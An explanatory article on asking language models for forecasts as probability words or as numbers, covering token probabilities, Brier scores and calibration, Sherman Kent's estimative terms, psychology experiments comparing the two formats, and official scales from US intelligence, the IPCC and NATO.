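# Eliciting forecasts from AI systems in words versus numbers

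## What it means to ask for a forecast in words or in numbers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write more text one piece at a time. People now use these models to forecast, which means estimating how probable an event is, such as a bill passing or a ceasefire holding until spring. The two common formats for a forecast are a number, such as "70%", and a word or phrase, such as "likely". Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a forecaster, human or model, to state a probability in a given format. The format can affect how accurate the forecasts are, how consistent they are with one another and how useful they are to other people.

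### One question, three answers

In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems. One question was whether OpenAI would file a first registration statement with the US securities regulator, a formal step towards selling shares to the public, before March 15, 2026.

The most direct answer is a *stated number*. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and for Yes. They must then finish with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%". A reader can use that number, say 15%, directly in an average, a bet or a score.

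A model can also answer with a *probability word*, such as "unlikely". Anyone can read it, but averaging or scoring it requires a *translation table*, which assigns each word a number or a range. The prompt can leave the choice of word open or supply a fixed list. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) leaves it open, giving the model a probability and asking for the single word or short phrase that describes it best. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and prints the tenth of the scale that each one covers next to it, so picking a phrase is close to picking a number.

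The remaining kind of answer is calculated from probabilities that the model assigns but doesn't write out. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software then selects one. If the prompt allows only Yes or No, a researcher can read the *token probabilities* of those two replies. If "Yes" gets 0.18 and "No" gets 0.72, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.20, a forecast of 20%.

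Researchers need no special access to ask a model for a forecast in words or numbers, but to get token probabilities they must either run the model on their own machines or use a provider that returns them. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, could get the twenty most probable tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek, but such access is shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned token probabilities and Google's Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro, leaving GPT as the only one of the three families that still did. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them from the frontier model Astra produced an error. For many of the strongest models, the only practical choice is therefore between asking for words and asking for numbers.

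Even when token probabilities are available, they need not match the probability of the event. Toney-Wails and Wails told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both models put almost 100% on "heads", and adding the word "fair" to the prompt hardly changed the figure. A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce that token, and "heads" is a perfectly good reply to the instruction. Similarly, a model that would write 30% when asked for a probability might still put 95% on the token "No" when limited to one word, because "No" is the better one-word answer. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes a further problem with longer answers. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability however confident the model is in the claim.

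Stated answers are not necessarily better than forecasts taken from token probabilities. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared the two on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, using small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Neither was consistently closer to the human crowd's forecasts. However, their token measure was an average over the whole generated answer, which is cruder than comparing Yes with No, and their stated answers were points on a scale from 1 to 10 with a verbal label at each end.

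In the technical literature, "verbalized confidence" usually means a written number. Hsiao uses it for a score from 0 to 100, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses it for "a single stated number". But usage varies. *Causal Evidence* calls its ten phrases "verbal confidence", and Lin and colleagues use "verbalized probability" for both "61%" and "medium confidence". Hsiao finds that verbalized confidence has overtaken token probabilities for recent GPT models that grade texts, but this doesn't show whether words work better than numbers, because the verbalized confidence there is itself a number.

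### Forecasts and confidence in an answer

Many tests of language models use questions with known answers, such as sums or trivia, rather than questions about the future. The model answers, then estimates the probability that its answer is right. This estimate is the model's *answer confidence*, which is a different quantity from a forecast.

*Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, distinguishes uncertainty about existing facts from uncertainty about things that may not be settled yet. Kent imagines an officer briefing on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield at a certain spot, which is as good as fact. The officer then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which somebody else knows to be true or false. Finally, the officer says the other side will "probably" lengthen the runways, which may be unknowable for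 now because the other side may not have decided. Answer confidence concerns the kind of uncertainty in the statement about the airfield's purpose, while many forecasts involve the kind in the statement about the runways.

There are a few reasons to doubt that results on how models rate their own answers carry over to forecasting. A model with perfect insight into its own knowledge could rate every factual answer at 0% or 100% and be right each time. No such insight is available for an event that is still open, which is why Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ask models for probabilities rather than the single most likely outcome. A model that rates its own answer has also already picked the candidate it favours, so its ratings will probably cluster near the top of the scale. A forecasting question is written by someone else, and the right answer may well be 3%. Finally,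 as Yuan and colleagues stress, forecasts should change as news comes in, whereas the answer to a sum doesn't change.

Still, a model probably shows some of the same habits when answering factual questions as when forecasting. One that favours round numbers, or uses "likely" for nearly everything, could easily do so in either task. Tests on factual questions are therefore evidence about forecasting, but weaker evidence than tests on forecasts.

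### What makes a set of forecasts good

A forecaster has good *calibration* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't by giving them different probabilities, and a forecaster can have either quality without the other.

The usual overall measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

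Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the event doesn't happen and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it does. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. The researcher sorts the forecasts into groups of similar probability, finds each group's gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In tests of answer confidence, the share of correct answers replaces the share of events that happened.

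Suppose three forecasters face the same twenty questions. Nine of the first ten events happen, and five of the other ten.

| Forecaster | Forecast for each of the first ten | Forecast for each of the other ten | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.170 |
| C | 95% | 70% | 0.125 | 0.191 |

B's squared error is 0.01 on each of nine questions, 0.81 on one, and 0.25 on each of the other ten, for a total of 3.4, or 0.17 per question. A is perfectly calibrated, since 14 of the 20 events happened, but has no discrimination. C is overconfident on both groups but still scores better than A because its forecasts distinguish the two groups. An ECE of zero is therefore weak evidence by itself that a forecaster is good.

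*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a standard decomposition in which the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. In the example, that last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone. B and C both get a credit of 0.04, and C gets a penalty of about 0.021.

The last term depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so raw Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which resolved after June 2025, without search or news. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only modestly better than the roughly 0.216 earned by giving every question the same probability, the overall share of Yes outcomes. Small gaps can also be meaningful. In the Forecasting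 Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from 2026, difficulty-adjusted scores were 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for a Grok model from a year later.

Both the Brier score and ECE need a number, so the score of a forecast given in words depends on the translation table as well as the forecaster. If the table translates "unlikely" as 15%, the Brier penalty is 0.0225 when the event doesn't happen. If it translates the word as 30%, the penalty for the same forecast is 0.09. A poor score may therefore reflect bad judgment or just a bad table. The table doesn't affect the discrimination credit, which depends only on which events received the same word.

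Two further properties, coherence and stability, describe how answers relate to one another. *Coherence* means obeying the rules of probability across related questions, so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100%. Yang and colleagues give the example of an incoherent forecaster who puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the same presidential election. *Stability* means giving the same forecast when someone rewords the question or the instruction without changing its meaning. Neither property guarantees accuracy, since a model that answered 50% to every question and to its opposite would pass both tests but its forecasts would be useless.

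### From Kent's odds table to trained models

Kent's essay grew out of a March 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff later asked what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planning staff had read it as much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

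Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven expressions and attached odds to them, then decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers, with five steps between impossibility and certainty:

| Expression | Probability | Margin, give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
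| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's table has no term for some probabilities, such as 15%. Kent was also not entirely consistent with it. The essay lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but Kent explained "unlikely" to readers as a chance of about one in four. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Kent regretfully conceded one of their arguments, that readers may take words loosely even when the writer uses them exactly. Official word scales did arrive later, and when psychologists eventually ran experiments, people forecast about equally well with words and numbers.

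Lin and colleagues studied this question in language models in 2022. They trained GPT-3, which often got arithmetic problems wrong, to state a confidence with each answer. The training examples were additions, subtractions and similar problems. The target confidence for each example was GPT-3's actual success rate on problems of that type, so if it got a type right 44% of the time, the target was "44%". In a second version, they replaced the percentage with one of five labels, each covering a fifth of the scale, and scored each label as the midpoint of its range. They tested both versions on unfamiliar problems.

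Numbers did better than word labels on problems with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.290, but labels did better on multiplication and division, with 0.127 against 0.155. When the researchers trained on multiplication and division instead, labels did better on both of the remaining sets. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the two formats perform about equally well seems fair.

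But the labels were arbitrary names (john, sam, matt, dan, tom) rather than probability words. The researchers had also tried "lowest" to "highest", but the names worked very slightly better. The comparison is therefore between a fine scale and a five-step scale, both learned from scratch. It leaves open what a model does with "likely", a word people already use. The researchers also tested only confidence in answers to arithmetic questions, and left forecasting to future work.

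### How well models forecast in late 2026

Model forecasters have since become very good. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional track records, on questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from data series. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms. However, the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's 2026 reply, *Not So Fast*, emphasizes this limitation. The company's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is sound, and the institute lists the same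 caveat.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that Metaculus's team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Most of the leading systems combine a language model with software that runs searches and combines several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

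Nearly all of this evidence comes from forecasts stated as numbers. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt, which required a percentage as the last line of each answer to a yes-or-no question. Yang and colleagues require a number between 0 and 1. These tournaments don't test whether the same systems would forecast as well in words.

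## Experiments with people: words against numbers

In the early 1980s, decision theorists generally advised people to state probabilities as numbers, because words are vague. Alf Zimmer, a psychologist at the University of Regensburg, argued in two papers from 1983 and 1984 that people would judge uncertain events better in words than in numbers. Other psychologists then tested this claim under tighter conditions and mostly found that the choice between words and numbers made little difference to accuracy.

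### Zimmer's case for words

*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) summarizes Zimmer's argument. People talked about uncertainty long before mathematical probability appeared in the seventeenth century, and Zimmer thought it unlikely that handling numerical probabilities had become automatic since then. Zimmer also thought that people usually make predictions by weighing arguments, not by computing. Answering with a number therefore requires a mode of thinking that takes "more mental effort", which Zimmer expected to leave more room for bias.

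Psychologists had already documented two biases in numerical answers. People are overconfident when they rate their answers to factual questions, and they change their minds too little when they get new evidence, a bias called conservatism. Zimmer looked for both biases in answers given in words. In one study, soldiers answered political science questions and described in words how likely they were to be right. Zimmer concluded that the soldiers were less overconfident than people who answer in numbers.

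The usual test for conservatism uses two bins, say one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another with the reverse. An experimenter picks a bin by flipping a coin, then draws chips from it, putting each one back. After three reds and one blue, the odds that this is the mostly red bin are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. People who answer in numbers tend to stay too close to 50%. Zimmer ran a version of this task in which one group answered in words and another in numbers, reported in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (a 1985 workshop paper, put online in 2013). Zimmer first measured what each person's expressions meant, so that both kinds of answer could go on the same scale. The word group came close to the correct probabilities. The number group did only slightly better than the participants in the original 1966 experiment.

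In the experiment closest to real forecasting, 24 bank clerks who dealt in foreign exchange predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark four weeks ahead. Twelve spoke as they would to a client, and the other twelve gave a percentage change. Zimmer reports that the group that spoke was more accurate and more consistent, but gives no figures. All 24 clerks were predicting the same exchange rate over the same four weeks, so one group may just have been lucky. The numbers were also sizes of a price move, not probabilities.

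The clerks explained their reasoning aloud. Those who answered in words considered both statistics, such as economic growth, and matters that are hard to quantify, such as the stability of the German government. Those who answered in numbers considered only factors that people usually express as numbers. If this pattern is general, the answer format affects which evidence forecasters use as well as how they report the result. Wallsten and Budescu thought the idea deserved follow-up.

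They were less impressed by Zimmer's evidence on accuracy. They agree with an earlier reviewer that the 1983 and 1984 studies were "problematic in certain ways". They don't list the problems, but the changes they made in their own retests suggest two. First, they gave participants a much richer vocabulary. *Talking probabilities* (Renooij and Witteman, 1999) reports that Zimmer's participants used an average of only 5.44 expressions. Second, they added closely matched numerical controls. Comparing new word answers with old numerical results can't separate the effect of the format from differences in the people, instructions or incentives.

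In one experiment in the workshop paper, thirty people predicted students' university results from their school grades and made the common mistake of predicting results that were too extreme. When Zimmer asked which way they had probably erred, 27 correctly said that the true results would be closer to average. Zimmer counts this in favour of words, but nobody answered the same question in numbers for comparison.

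The evidence on mental effort is mixed too. Zimmer had people estimate how often they had seen features they weren't paying attention to. Their estimates were more precise in words, and a first estimate in words interfered less with a second one. But Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, found that people compared numbers faster and more easily than words. They showed twenty people pairs of expressions and asked them to pick the higher or the lower as fast as they could, with the numbers spelled out ("thirty-five %") so that reading time would be similar. Comparing two expressions isn't the same as producing a forecast, so this doesn't refute Zimmer, but it does make it hard to believe that numbers always take more effort.

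### Testing the same people in both formats

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) ran the most thorough test of accuracy. Participants rated how confident they were that statements about geography, demography and history were true. Half the statements were true and half were their false counterparts, such as "Peru has more people than Chile" and "Chile has more people than Peru". The task measured confidence about facts rather than forecasting.

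Each person answered in words in one session and in numbers in another, so differences between people couldn't explain differences between the formats. For the word session, participants chose their own limited sets of phrases. They then made further judgments, which the researchers used to derive a membership function for each phrase, a curve showing how well each probability from 0 to 1 fits that phrase for that person. This let the researchers score "likely" by what it meant to the person who had used it. The researchers also used three payoff schemes, in case incentives helped one format more than the other.

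The two formats produced virtually identical probability scores and score components, and this held for every payoff group. The payoffs changed how people spread their answers over the scale and how overconfident they were, but these changes didn't depend on the format. Judgments of opposite statements were nearly coherent in both formats, adding up to about 100%.

People used the middle of the scale more often when they answered in numbers than in words, and they were more overconfident in words. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that both differences could have the same cause. Someone with only a vague opinion can write "50%", which is equally defensible whether the statement proves true or false. With words, the same person can express a weak opinion honestly, so they have less need for the middle category. The overconfidence measure excluded the middle category, so it would have left out many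 of these weak opinions in the number session but counted them in the word session.

Suppose a participant leans slightly towards believing certain statements, and 55% of them are true. In the number session the participant writes "50%", and the measure excludes the answer. In the word session the participant writes "fairly likely", by which they mean 65%, and the measure records 10 points of overconfidence. The expected Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.25 for the number and about 0.258 for the phrase. On this explanation, people are about equally overconfident in both formats, and the usual measure understates their overconfidence when they answer in numbers. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

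Rapoport and colleagues (1990) retested Zimmer's result on revising opinions, again having each person answer in both formats in separate sessions. According to Wallsten and Budescu, participants built their own vocabularies, and the researchers measured the meanings of the 14 to 16 phrases each person used most. Payments rewarded careful answers. The results were complicated, but the two formats were nearly equal, without the large advantage for words that Zimmer had found.

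Most of these tests come from one group of researchers. Renooij and Witteman, who were not part of it, also saw no grounds for preferring either format, but they reviewed largely the same studies. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied probability judgments in national security and found that giving numbers made assessors more overconfident, especially the weaker ones. The 1993 result was the opposite, so it is unclear which format generally makes people more overconfident.

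### Decisions based on the forecasts

A forecast can be accurate and still lead to a poor decision if the reader misunderstands it. In Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988), participants first described probabilities shown by the size of a coloured sector on a wheel. Wallsten and Budescu report that twenty people used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities, and that a phrase typically covered a wider range than a number did. Participants then bid for lotteries whose chances appeared as numbers, as pictures or in words they had supplied earlier. Their bids were almost identical across the formats, but with numbers they won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less.

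These participants were reading their own words, which should be easier than reading someone else's. But when Budescu and Wallsten (1990) had one person describe the wheel and another place the bid, average bids and expected gains were again the same for words and numbers.

Erev and Cohen (1990) used real events, asking sports writers and broadcasters to forecast basketball outcomes, such as whether one player would outscore another, in both words and numbers. Students then ranked gambles on these events, knowing only the forecasts and the prizes. Their rankings were much better than chance, and equally good with either format. Of the decision experiments, this one is the most relevant to forecasting because the experts had to judge events with no known probability.

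Tsao and Wallsten (1994) found an exception. One person described the probability of an event, in words or numbers, and another estimated how many times in 100 it would occur. Words and numbers led to equally accurate estimates when there were two possible outcomes, but words led to less accurate ones when there were four. They had earlier found that the meanings of phrases, especially those for low and medium probabilities, depend on the number of outcomes. A candidate with a 40% chance is behind in a two-way race but may be the favourite in a four-way one, so "likely" could fit only the four-way race. If the forecaster and the reader adjust for this differently, the reader's estimate will be less accurate.

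People can also choose differently with words and numbers even when their average results are equal. González-Vallejo and colleagues (1994) had people rank gambles in which bigger prizes came with lower chances of winning. People's rankings followed the prizes when the chances were given in words, and the probabilities when they were given in numbers. The researchers had designed half the sets so that the gambles with bigger prizes were better on average, which favored words, and the other half so that the gambles with better chances were, which favored numbers. Wallsten and Budescu infer that people give more weight to information when it is more precise.

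Words can make choices more consistent. People often choose one lottery over another but then bid more for the one they rejected. In *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992) gave sixty decision makers forecasts from six analysts and found fewer of these reversals when the forecasts used words instead of numbers.

*Words or Numbers?* (2025) is less favourable to words. The experiment compared the prices set for uncertain prospects by 51 participants who read numbers and 149 who read words. People varied widely in how they translated the same phrase into a number, with standard deviations between about 11 and 17 percentage points. The ambiguity of the words affected decisions even after the researchers allowed for mistranslation.

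### Why vaguer words can do as well on average

Decisions were about equally good with words and numbers, even though words are much vaguer. Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that readers settle on a single value when they have to act, because a decision such as a bid requires a definite amount. Someone who reads "likely" might accept anything from 60% to 85% as its meaning, but when bidding they pick one value in that range, usually one that fits the word well. Over many decisions, the values that are too high and those that are too low roughly cancel out.

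Numbers also have less of an advantage than they seem to. People treat someone else's number as approximate, so they may read "70%" as "somewhere around 70%". Forecasters are also about equally accurate in words and in numbers. The average decision is therefore similar with either format, although decisions based on words vary more.

That variation matters more for forecasts than for these lotteries. If a translation misses the intended probability by a random amount that averages zero, the expected Brier score rises by the variance of that amount. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01. The spreads in *Words or Numbers?* would add roughly 0.013 to 0.027. For comparison, the difficulty-adjusted scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Grok model from a year later differ by 0.015. The experiments that found equal accuracy avoided most of this increase by measuring what each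 participant meant by the words.

### The preference paradox

In a survey of 442 students by Wallsten and colleagues, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Wallsten and Budescu report that 35% held both preferences, as did 47% of the decision makers in Erev and Cohen's study. Erev and Cohen called this combination the preference paradox. Almost nobody had the reverse preferences.

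The students found words easier, more natural and more personal, and numbers more precise, so it makes sense that they would want to use words when speaking but hear numbers when listening. Most would also switch to numbers if they had solid evidence or the matter was important enough to justify the effort.

Speakers may also have self-serving reasons for choosing words. Dhami and Mandel note in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that words can help people save face. A forecaster who said "a good chance" is harder to pin down than one who said "80%". But Erev and Cohen found little evidence that experts choose words to avoid blame. Juanchich and Sirota report in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* that the basketball experts didn't use words more often when the readers had money at stake.

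The precision of what people know seems to matter more, and they mostly seem to choose words when their knowledge is vague. Juanchich and Sirota let people answer however they liked. In interviews, people used words for 83% of answers about obscure facts and 75% of answers about what another person would do, but only 36% of answers about dice and cards. A written version gave similar results. In a third experiment, people saw a pie chart with the exact probability for every question. They then used words at nearly the same rate for all three kinds of question, with 42% for facts, 41% for people's behaviour and 41% for dice and cards.

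### Which explanations could apply to a language model

Zimmer's argument from history and effort applies only weakly to a language model. Children learn "maybe" and "likely" years before "percent", but a model learns all of them from the same body of text, and writing "70%" takes it about as much computation as writing "likely". A model also has no reputation to protect, but it could pick up the habits of people who do, because it learns from what they wrote. If people mostly reserve numbers for dice, polls and weather, a model may have seen few numerical probabilities for events such as a coup or a resignation. It might also overuse "50%" without any of the human reasons for doing so.

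The bank clerks' behaviour could carry over more directly to AI models. A model's answer depends on its instructions, so asking for a number might lead it to rely more on statistics and less on evidence that is hard to quantify. Researchers could check for this by comparing the reasoning a model writes before answering in each format, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced the answer. They could also reduce the effect by telling the model to consider the same list of factors in both formats, much as Metaculus does for its bots.

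The explanation for equal average quality concerns how readers turn words into numbers, so it doesn't depend on the forecaster being human. But it holds only if the errors cancel out, which Wallsten and colleagues could expect because they had measured each participant's vocabulary. A model's "likely" may differ systematically from a typical person's, and a translation table based on human answers would then be wrong in the same direction every time.

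## What probability words mean to people, and scales that fix their meaning

A consistent mistranslation can make a good forecaster look worse. Suppose a forecaster uses "likely" to mean 85%, and the events they call likely do happen 85% of the time, but the scorer translates the word as 75%. The expected score is 0.85 × 0.25² + 0.15 × 0.75² = 0.1375, compared with 0.1275 if the scorer had used 85%. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the 10-point error, and collecting more forecasts from the same person doesn't reduce it.

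### One person's "likely"

The most complete way to record what a word means to someone is a membership function, a curve that shows how well the word fits each probability. A value of 1 means the probability is a perfect example of the word, 0 means the word doesn't cover it at all, and values in between mean a partial fit. Researchers used this kind of curve to score people's word answers in the 1993 accuracy test. The curve isn't a probability distribution, so the area under it needn't be 1. Someone could regard every probability from 70% to 80% as a perfect example of "likely".

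Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, derived such curves from comparisons. They showed people two spinners at a time, each with a sector representing a probability, and asked which one a word such as "doubtful" described better, and by how much. Having people rate directly how well a word fits each probability is quicker. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, tried both methods and got fuzzier curves from the direct ratings, so some of the measured vagueness comes from the method.

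A score needs a single number. One candidate is the peak of the curve, and another is an average of all probabilities weighted by their membership:

W = ∫ p·μ(p) dp ÷ ∫ μ(p) dp

Here μ(p) is the membership of probability p, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. With evenly spaced measurements, sums can replace the integrals. Suppose someone rates "likely" as follows and gives every other multiple of 0.1 a zero:

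| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The memberships add up to 3.0. Multiplying each by its probability and adding the results gives 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.56 + 0.80 + 0.45 = 2.21, so W = 2.21 / 3.0 ≈ 0.74. This average is below the peak of 0.80 because the tail is longer on the low side. Wallsten and Budescu treat the choice between such measures as an open question. So even with a full record of what someone means by a word, the number it translates to can be uncertain by a few percentage points.

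Most of the curves researchers have measured rise to a peak and then fall, but a sizeable minority only rise or only fall. In one experiment, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a peak, and 25% fell steadily as the probability rose from zero. For people with falling curves, the word fits an event better the closer its probability is to zero. Those whose curves had a peak seem to reserve "unlikely" for events with some real chance of happening.

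These curves also predict behaviour in other tasks. Wallsten and Budescu report that the curves predicted which of two phrases people would prefer for a given spinner. In the speeded comparisons by Jaffe-Katz and colleagues, a model that included the curves predicted response times 70% better than one without them.

Even for one person, a probability word can cover a wide range of probabilities. When participants in the 1986 study gave the lowest and highest probability that a word could represent, the median gap was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and over 0.5 for "possible". Even a translation table made for one person can't remove this vagueness. In the experiment where people described coloured wheels, the variation in one person's use of a phrase was larger than the variation between people about half the time.

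### Differences between people

Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, published in early 2026, gives the results of an online quiz that asked people to put a number on each of 19 phrases. Thimons's *Tidy Tuesday* (2026) tabulates the answers of 5,174 participants, and the table below shows some of them. The third column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation (points) |
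|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 12.4 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 17.7 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 10.9 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

If forecasters mean by these words what they said in the quiz, replacing each word with its average answer adds about 0.011 to the expected Brier score for "likely" and 0.042 for "realistic possibility". According to Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, British intelligence agencies officially define "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance, well below the median answer of 60%.

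The figures are somewhat rough. More than half the answers were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Thimons's table keeps every answer, while Kucharski's own analysis drops those more than four standard deviations from the average, to reduce the effect of people misreading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Such misreadings probably explain why "highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely" in Thimons's table. Participants were mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, and highly educated, so the general public may disagree more about what the words mean.

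People interested in forecasting also disagree about what probability words mean. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a Good Judgment workshop whose participants learn that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a 1961 plan to topple Cuba's government a "fair chance" of success. When participants were asked what probability that meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

### The same word on different subjects

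The quiz showed phrases without any context. Wallsten and Budescu cite studies of political forecasters and of students in which people disagreed more about the meaning of most expressions when they appeared in a specific context. The spreads in the table therefore probably understate how much people disagree about these phrases in real forecasts.

How people interpret a probability word depends partly on how common the event is. The US National Weather Service has long had a fixed vocabulary for rain. Under its 1984 rules, forecasters could describe a 10% or 20% chance of rain only as "slight chance", 30% to 50% only as "chance", and 60% or 70% only as "likely". In the 1986 study, weather forecasters interpreted the same words in medical statements. On average, they read "chance" as 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common, and as 18% when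 it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare.

This shows that people who have used a word in one fixed sense for years may not use it that way for other subjects. Wallsten and Budescu take it as a strong sign that "meanings cannot be legislated", which goes a little far, since the official rule covered only rain and the forecasters may well have followed it there. The finding also matters for a set of forecasting questions that mixes common and rare events, because a table with one number for "chance" would tend to be too low for the common events and too high for the rare ones.

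People also assign higher probabilities to the same phrase when the outcome is good, such as a child passing a test, than when it is bad, such as the child failing. The evidence on severity is mixed. One study found that people assigned higher probabilities when a medical outcome was more serious, but cancer patients interpreted the phrases in much the same way for death as for illness.

Readers also tend to place a phrase closer to 50% than the writer intended. A table built from readers' interpretations would therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they are.

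### Averages over many groups

Individual differences shrink when researchers average over large groups. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected average meanings for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, even though instructions and context differed. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. An earlier study, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), measured 18 expressions in three ways, with very consistent results, and found that "probable" and "likely" were numerically synonymous. Both have a median of 75% in Kucharski's quiz.

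Mosteller and Youtz also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that "very" halves the distance between a word's probability and the nearer end of the scale. The quiz used "highly" rather than "very", but its results fit the rule closely. The average for "likely" was 72.6%, so "highly likely" should be about 86%, and participants said 85.3%. The average for "unlikely" was 19%, so "highly unlikely" should be 9.5%, and participants said 9.2%.

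The average meanings of probability words are stable enough to make a reasonable default table for converting words to numbers when the forecasters are a large and varied group. They are less useful for a single forecaster, who could easily mean 60% or 85% by "likely", and a language model requires separate measurements. All these averages also reflect what people say the words mean, which may differ from how often events happen after someone calls them "likely".

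### Official scales

Mosteller and Youtz hoped that their averages would help to standardize the language. Several organizations have tried to do so by decree. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for analysts in a directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has a scale for its own reports. Their ranges are as follows:

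| Expression (US / IPCC, where they differ) | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | below 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | below 33% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | above 90% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | above 99% |

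The US ranges meet end to end, but the IPCC ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". NATO's scale has five steps: "highly unlikely" (below 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "highly likely" (above 90%). An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" on the US scale but "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales.

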